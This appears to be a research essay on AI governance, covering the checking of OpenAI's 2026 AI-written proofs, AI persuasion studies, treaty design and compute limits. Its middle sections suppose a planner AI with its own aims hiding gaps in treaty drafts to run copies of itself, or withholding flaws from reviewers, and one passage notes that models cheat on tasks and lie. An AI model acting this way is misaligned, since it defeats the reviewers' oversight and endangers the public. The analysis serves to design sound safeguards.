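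OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 shows how much this kind of checking matters. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the release included Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

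One of the proofs with a Lean version was of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is very hard to compute. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood this proof or almost any of the others. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her, told him the manuscript read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

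Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three came from a group of results that had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

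Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results. The model had used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on an average result, so people may spend far longer checking a proof without a Lean version than the AI spent writing it.

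OpenAI had released a smaller set in August, with ten results over 249 pages and a Lean proof for each. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, notes that a machine can re-check each proof. A reader who trusts Lean can therefore skip most of the pages and check only the formal statements of the results.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Somebody still has to read the formal statements, because Lean confirms only the statement in the code. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and released a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the proof did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the code solved the problem, but in a different way from the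 paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two separate proofs.

A mismatch between the formal statement and the advertised claim is more serious. In October OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which underpins modern particle physics. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which doesn't meet the official description of the prize problem unless the solver also proves further properties. Press reports presented the committee's assessment as confirmation of a major result. Lean cannot settle the dispute, because its kernel checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

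The same thing could happen with a plan to control AI. Suppose an AI proved that inspectors would catch every registered cluster of chips that exceeded a training limit. Lean could confirm every step of the proof, but someone could still train a dangerous model on an unregistered cluster.

Lean could not check most of a treaty, because no axioms describe how a government will respond to an inspection. But Lean's developers originally meant it to verify that software works as intended, so engineers might use it to check the code inside the tamper-resistant chip controls that Scher and colleagues want. The proof would cover only the code, so engineers would still have to test whether somebody could open the chip and bypass the code.

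### Persuasion that people can partly explain

An AI might also persuade leaders to sign a treaty by methods no observer could understand. But so far, AI's persuasive power seems to have a fairly ordinary explanation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants. They tested how well 19 language models could change people's views on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. With a 51 per cent increase, a model that had moved people's opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale would move them by about 15. Tailoring the message to the individual and using a bigger model were likely to matter less.

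The extra training and better instructions made the models more persuasive largely by getting them to bring more information into the conversation, quickly and strategically. This technique is familiar from political campaigns. The same changes also made the models' claims less accurate, and someone who knows exactly how the technique works may still be unable to check the claims as fast as they arrive. The results are averages over many conversations, so they do not show why any one person changed her mind.

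*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), a follow-up by the same group, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It compared AI with ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, but coached experts did as well as an AI limited to human speed and message length. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write and how fast, rather than from knowing something about the human mind that people don't. The experiments used text conversations with members of the public, so they are weaker evidence about how a head of government with advisers and weeks to decide would respond, or about much more capable AI.

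A message can be easy to read even if it was hard to find. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can write many replies and send the one most likely to persuade, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. If it writes 1,000 replies and discards 999, the recipient reads a few ordinary sentences but doesn't see the selection process that gives them much of their power.

### The choices a review does not examine

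Selection matters much more if the AI that writes a plan has aims of its own. Suppose a treaty has ten clauses, and reviewers would accept either of two wordings for each. One clause might count chips by building or by network, and another might require reports every six months or every year. Reviewers would then approve any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible drafts.

The planner submits one draft, and the reviewers approve it. They have established that it is one of the 1,024 acceptable drafts, but not why the planner chose it over the others. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no decisions, or ten *bits* of information, and the reviewers examined none of those decisions.

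Suppose that in only one of the drafts, the ten wordings together leave a certain kind of data centre uninspected, and that the planner could run copies of itself there. A drafter who did not know about the gap and chose the wordings at random would produce that draft about 0.1 per cent of the time, while a planner that knew about the gap and wanted it would do so every time. The text would be identical in both cases, and each clause would look reasonable on its own.

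Reviewers can reduce this freedom by adding requirements. Each one that rules out half the remaining drafts removes one bit, and ten such requirements would leave a single draft. But reviewers would have to think of the right requirements, and the danger comes from the gaps they have not thought of.

Brevity helps here, although it did not help with move 37. A treaty with a hundred two-way choices has about 10³⁰ possible drafts, while one with three has eight. But the number of choices is only a rough guide to the danger, because a single choice about who commands the inspectors may do far more harm than a hundred choices about punctuation.

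This problem mostly doesn't arise with proofs. Claude might have found a thousand different proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis, but once people have fixed the statement, any proof that the proof checker's kernel accepts establishes the same theorem, so it hardly matters why Claude chose one of them. The reason matters more for treaties, because two that pass the same review can have very different effects.

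### Picking a draft at random

The reviewers could pick one of the acceptable drafts at random instead of letting the planner choose. If people had written both wordings of every clause, the reviewers could toss a coin for each of the ten clauses, and they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the draft with the gap.

Picking a draft at random works only if the planner did not also shape the set of drafts. Suppose the planner wrote the 1,024 drafts and put a gap that suited it in half of them. A random draw would pick a draft with the gap half the time. If the gap were in every draft, the draw would make no difference. A planner could also influence the set less directly, for example by advising reviewers on what counts as acceptable or by deciding which clauses to leave open.

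Drawing a draft at random removes any manipulation from the planner's choice, but it also removes the help an honest planner would have given. An honest planner would have used its ten bits to choose the best draft, perhaps avoiding a wording that it foresaw would cause a dispute five years later. The overseers in Shah's MONA research accept a similar loss when they reward an AI only for steps whose value they can see.

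### The same rule from two authors

Even a one-sentence plan can contain ten bits of hidden choice. Suppose a rule bans training an AI with more than *N* × 10²¹ FLOP, and reviewers would accept any whole number from 1 to 1,024 for *N*. The rule is easy to read with any of these values, the highest of which puts the limit close to the ceiling in MIRI's proposed treaty.

Now suppose that a new training method, unknown to any human, could produce a dangerous AI with 300 × 10²¹ FLOP. A committee of people might well set *N* at 400 out of ignorance, while a superhuman planner might do so deliberately, to leave the method available. Reviewers who understood the rule perfectly could not tell the two cases apart.

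The difference between accidental and deliberate gaps matters most when a plan has several safeguards. Suppose it has five, and each has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious gap by accident. If the accidents are independent, all five safeguards will have gaps in only 1 in 100,000 cases. A planner that understood the gaps could arrange them so that one project got past every safeguard. Engineers often rely on human mistakes being independent when they add a backup, but they could not do so if a single planner with its own aims had designed both the main system and the backup.

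The plan's mechanism may still be as easy to follow as the Montreal Protocol's, so none of this shows that a powerful plan must be too complex for people to understand. But people could understand how a plan works and still have to trust whoever chose its details.

The treaties and export controls of the past do not settle whether people should trust an AI with those choices, because people wrote them. A superhuman planner could leave a gap that no reader would recognise. Human authors also had their own aims, and diplomats try to slip useful wording past one another, but a government reading a rival's draft has a good idea of what the rival wants, and its lawyers know roughly as much as the lawyers who wrote it. The worst weaknesses were often visible in the text. Anyone who read the Biological Weapons Convention could see that it did not provide for inspections.

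Governments could write the plan themselves and ask an AI only to look for flaws, so that people still made the choices. People can often check whether a reported flaw is real, so a false report would do limited harm. But an AI with its own aims could deliberately not report a flaw that served them.

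## Whether simple measures can last, or new engineering is needed to finish the job

Treaties, export controls and threats mostly stop people from doing something. Nobody learns from them how to build a safe superintelligence, so the danger returns if these measures lapse. A *holding measure* delays dangerous AI for as long as people maintain it. A *lasting solution* is a change that makes the delay unnecessary.

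Smallpox shows the difference between a holding measure and a lasting solution. Countries had to keep vaccinating their own people as long as travellers could bring the disease back. Once a worldwide campaign had eradicated smallpox in humans, governments could stop vaccinating the public and had only to guard the remaining laboratory stocks.

### Destroying every chip factory

In an online exchange in November 2021, a critic suggested to Yudkowsky a pivotal act that anyone could think of: launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. This was a thought experiment, and a real attack would have been a catastrophe in itself. The example is still useful because it is about the simplest way to stop AI development.

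Yudkowsky replied that the attack would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let them build an AGI on the old chips. He expected the world to be different by then, but not obviously better.

The critic answered that if AI was going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would give people 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. The critic also asked whether Yudkowsky would call anything besides solving alignment pivotal. Yudkowsky said that microscopic machines would count if they melted every GPU farm and stopped anyone from networking more than one GPU. He said this would suspend AGI development indefinitely, "pending an unlock", whereas the attack on the factories would only cause a costly delay.

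How much a ten-year delay helps depends on what people need to learn. The delay is long enough if alignment takes eight years, but if it takes fifty, people would have to find a way to extend the delay by another forty.

Another participant thought that if people could think of a workable pivotal act, they would already be carrying it out. They argued that ordinary innovators can build on one another's work without a deadline, whereas a pivotal act must rely on what people know now, before somebody builds an AGI. That fairly describes an act that must finish the job at once, but a holding measure that worked would remove the deadline, and people could keep learning after it began.

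Governments could also close the factories peacefully. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that chip manufacturing is centralised enough for states, but not terrorists, to control the pace of progress in computing. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, a commenter suggested that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their GPUs, along with the chip factories and the most advanced lithography machines, and disperse the engineers. The commenter thought that if the agreement then collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, and governments could use that time to revive the agreement.

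One of Plan A's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. The author argued that a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little under Plan A, but in a world without a chip industry it might improve its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred and come within a few years of automating AI research. The commenter replied that most GPUs break after about five years of use, and put the chance that spies would find the project at over 70 per cent.

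Chip failures would stop such a project only if its algorithms improved slowly. If a fifth of its chips fail each year and cannot be replaced, but its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, its effective computing power still grows 2.4-fold annually (0.8 × 3). That power falls only if the algorithms improve by less than 25 per cent a year. Even destroying the chip industry might therefore not be enough without some limit on research.

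### How quickly better algorithms erode a limit

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them ran for a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A training run of that size would legally need approval, but no inspector would watch the chips. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A common outside estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times what the small cluster could do in a year.

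Better algorithms would close that gap. If they become *r* times as efficient each year, a one-year run on the small cluster could match GPT-4 after log(100) ÷ log(*r*) years. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). The other rates in the table are assumptions that show how much the answer depends on *r*. The last column uses another illustrative assumption, that training a dangerous system with today's methods would take 10²⁷ FLOP.

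| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the cluster could match GPT-4 | Years until it could match a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25 | 47 |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 21 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.1 |

GPT-4 is only a yardstick here. People have used it widely without losing control of the world, and nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need. The speed of the chips is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues' timetable has 16 H100s reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, which implies that the chips run about 2.5 times as fast as in this calculation. At the threefold rate, that higher speed would shorten each wait by about ten months.

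A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress and so lengthen the waits, because the treaty would ban much of the research and researchers need large computers to discover or test some improvements. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depended on scale or computing power, but gave no calculation. If a halt cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.2 times, the wait for a GPT-4 equivalent would grow from about 4 years to 25.

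Governments could also keep lowering the limit. At the threefold rate, they would have to cut the permitted cluster by two-thirds each year to keep the same control over what people could build. The limit would fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

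Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the *transformer*, the neural network design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Governments could track a steady trend and prepare for a limit to stop working, but a jump might give them little warning. Researchers might also find an alternative to deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, that needs far less computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on computing would stop working after such a discovery.

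### Whether governments can slow the algorithms

The critic who wanted Plan A to penalise publishing dangerous methods, instead of requiring openness, argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers published their discoveries. Google published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

Plan A predicts that publication will weaken one motive for research, because a company that must share a discovery cannot keep the profits to itself. Other readers doubted this, since a company could still benefit from being first and the freedom to publish might attract talented researchers. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a podcast host reported that one of the plan's co-authors had found the point about talent compelling and had accepted that regulation would have to do the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown". This answers the charge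 that the plan relies on openness alone, but it means the plan depends heavily on regulators.

The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry did not trust regulators with that job, and explained why with an invented scenario. In it, an Indian company describes a new training method too vaguely for anyone else to reconstruct it fully. Academics notice that the company's model seems subtly cleverer, although standard tests do not show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that may be harming fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied something like the method. A month later, signs appear that it may make models more deceptive, and by then the president would have to threaten a war to reverse its spread.

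The commenter guessed that regulators could at most halve the rate of progress. If they halved it, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would take two years instead of one, and the small cluster would match GPT-4 after about eight years instead of four. Regulators would have to decide which of many small improvements mattered before everyone had adopted them. The story illustrates this real difficulty, but it is invented and so is not evidence that regulators would fail.

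### Reliably safe advanced AI

The most direct lasting solution would be a reliable way to make advanced AI do what people intend, but nobody knows how to do this for superintelligence. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers inside a model, and Scher and colleagues say that no one can tell with any certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Models also cheat on tasks and lie to users, even though their developers try to prevent it.

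Experts do not even agree on which ideas to reject. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* criticises Elon Musk's theory that an AI that valued truth would keep humans alive because they help generate it. The essay argues that AI science must be immature if its practitioners have not loudly rejected this theory. Their silence is weak evidence, because scientists in mature fields also ignore many bad theories. Better evidence is that no AI researcher can calculate whether a superintelligence will be safe, the way a structural engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold.

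People could test this solution in stages, up to a point. Researchers can train a weak model, look for deception, change the training and try again. Scher and colleagues suggest that before lifting the halt, governments might require years of success and agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want a single project under worldwide monitoring to take the next steps.

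The last stage is the problem because the first AI able to overpower humanity would differ from every system researchers had tested safely. If a method had worked on 200 weaker models without a failure, and the next model were just like them, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the method's chance of failing on it was below about 1.5 per cent. But if the next model could recognise a test and the others could not, the earlier successes would be much weaker evidence that the method would work.

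The choice of holding measure affects how much researchers could learn. MIRI's treaty would confine them to models at roughly today's level or below. Plan A would give them years to work with AI systems about as capable as people. Those systems would be more dangerous if the controls failed, but they would also make better test subjects and assistants. For this reason, one participant in the discussion thought a pause that made little use of AI would bring much less benefit than Plan A.

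Even a proven method would not end the danger if careless developers could ignore it. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said that solving alignment would leave a social problem, which looked easier but which he did not know how to solve. Somebody would still have to use the aligned AI to protect the world, and he expected no government to understand why. Safe AI could defend people against unsafe AI, but Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would always work. They give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology that is cheap to use and very hard to defend against. Even if defenders could eventually secure every important computer, attackers might strike first.

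### Emulating human brains

A *brain emulation* would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a commenter suggested emulating some wise people, running the emulations at high speed, and trusting them to find a way to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence. The emulations would begin with human values, so nobody would have to work out how to train those values into a machine.

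Nobody knows how much detail an accurate emulation would need. It is also unclear whether an emulated person would keep good judgement after years of running faster than everyone else, or after altering their own mind, as the commenter expected the emulations to do.

Scientists could begin by simulating small animals and comparing each simulation's behaviour with the real animal's. However, a fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion, so a successful fly simulation would still be far from a human one. It also couldn't show whether an emulated person would be wise. To test that, researchers would have to run the emulation slowly, question it and compare its answers with the original person's. At a thousand times normal speed, it would live through a century in about five weeks, too fast for its supervisors to keep up.

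Early work on brain emulation could also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Arbital's older list of pivotal events included both fast-running emulated people and a brain scan detailed enough to reveal how the brain learns, which quickly led to an unaligned AI.

A limit on computing would probably make emulation harder as well. *Slowing Moore's Law* concludes that governments could delay brain emulation by regulating chip factories. Governments could exempt emulation projects from a halt, but someone might then use an exempt data centre to train a forbidden AI.

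### Making people more intelligent

Others would use a long delay to raise human intelligence by editing genes or connecting brains to computers. Enhanced people would still have to solve the alignment problem or decide how to live without superintelligence, so enhancement would be only a step towards a lasting solution.

The methods for raising human intelligence are at different stages. Kman, the pseudonymous co-author of a well-known online essay on editing adults' genes, said in the AI Futures Project discussion that the essay had been much too optimistic, and that adult editing would need big breakthroughs both in making the edits and in delivering them to the brain. Kman thought genetic engineering before birth was quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. A Plan A co-author did not expect devices connecting brains to computers to raise intelligence by three or four standard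 deviations, or 45 to 60 IQ points.

Enhancement allows more gradual testing than the other proposals do. Doctors could begin with small changes, follow the children's health, and stop if something went wrong. But the tests would be slow. If a safe method took 20 years to develop and the first children became researchers at 25, they would start 45 years from now. At the threefold rate, the small unmonitored cluster would have overtaken even the 10²⁷ FLOP run decades earlier.

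More intelligent people might not make safer choices about AI. A supporter of enhancing human intelligence argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, people might build superintelligence without noticing the danger, so a world with higher IQs should do better. The Plan A author pointed out that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent and are racing to build superintelligence. Intelligence may help people see the danger, but it does not remove the money, prestige and fear of rivals that push them to race. The supporter conceded that some enhanced people might race, but expected most to want to stop the others.

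### Machines that police all hardware

Yudkowsky's GPU-melting machines would enforce a delay without relying on governments to renew it. They would still be a holding measure, since the danger could return if somebody switched them off, but they would come close to a lasting solution if they could keep working for centuries and nobody could misuse the unlock mechanism.

Even if engineers could build the machines, the machines would have to recognise what to destroy. Participants in the 2021 exchange pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs. Chip designers might learn which features the machines looked for and build an AI chip without those features, and other people might spread a training run over many small computers. Destroying every computer would stop AI but ruin the economy. A defender replied that anyone with such machines could respond with further moves.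 That is plausible, but each response would be another chance to destroy something by mistake.

Engineers could test in a sealed laboratory whether a machine could tell a GPU from a pocket calculator, but they could learn how billions of machines would behave across the planet only by releasing them. Yudkowsky also noted that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things, or let their owner threaten to. Their safety would therefore depend on who controlled them as well as whether they worked.

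Tamper-resistant controls inside chips are a much more modest way to police hardware. Experts could try to break trial versions, and engineers could fix the weaknesses they found and test again before governments relied on the controls. But governments would still have to find the chips that lacked them.

### Whether people could learn enough before a delay failed

Governments can begin a delay without knowing how long alignment will take. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They prefer an agreement that could last for decades, because leaders could end it early if alignment turned out to be easy. Extending a short agreement would be harder, since the parties would have to negotiate again while some of them were preparing to race.

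Simple holding measures can last a long time. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it now has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea acquired them after leaving. The world has survived these failures so far. Scher and colleagues argue that the world could not count on surviving a superintelligence built by one country.

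A long delay might also improve relations between countries. The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry hoped that in a hundred years the United States and China might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. He compared this with Europe's progress since 1926. But that century also included the Second World War, and an agreement on AI would have to survive any similar war.

Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 10 years, 36 per cent of lasting 20, and 10 per cent of lasting the 45 years that enhanced researchers might need. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the chances are about 90, 82 and 64 per cent. The real risk would change over time, perhaps falling as inspectors gained experience or rising as better algorithms made secret projects easier.

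The consequences of a collapse would depend on what people had done during the delay. A critic of limits on training argued that a cap held for a decade would make it easy for a rogue developer to build a far more powerful AI than anyone else's. This is a serious objection to a cap on training alone, because companies could keep making chips and improving algorithms until somebody broke the cap. The objection is weaker against an agreement that also restricts chips and research, because a developer who broke it would have fewer chips and less advanced algorithms.

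Leaders might also end the delay on purpose. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. For example, 15 years into a halt, a government might suspect a rival of running such a project when alignment researchers said they needed another ten years. The government could wait and risk the rival building superintelligence first, or it could go ahead using methods that its own experts considered unfinished.
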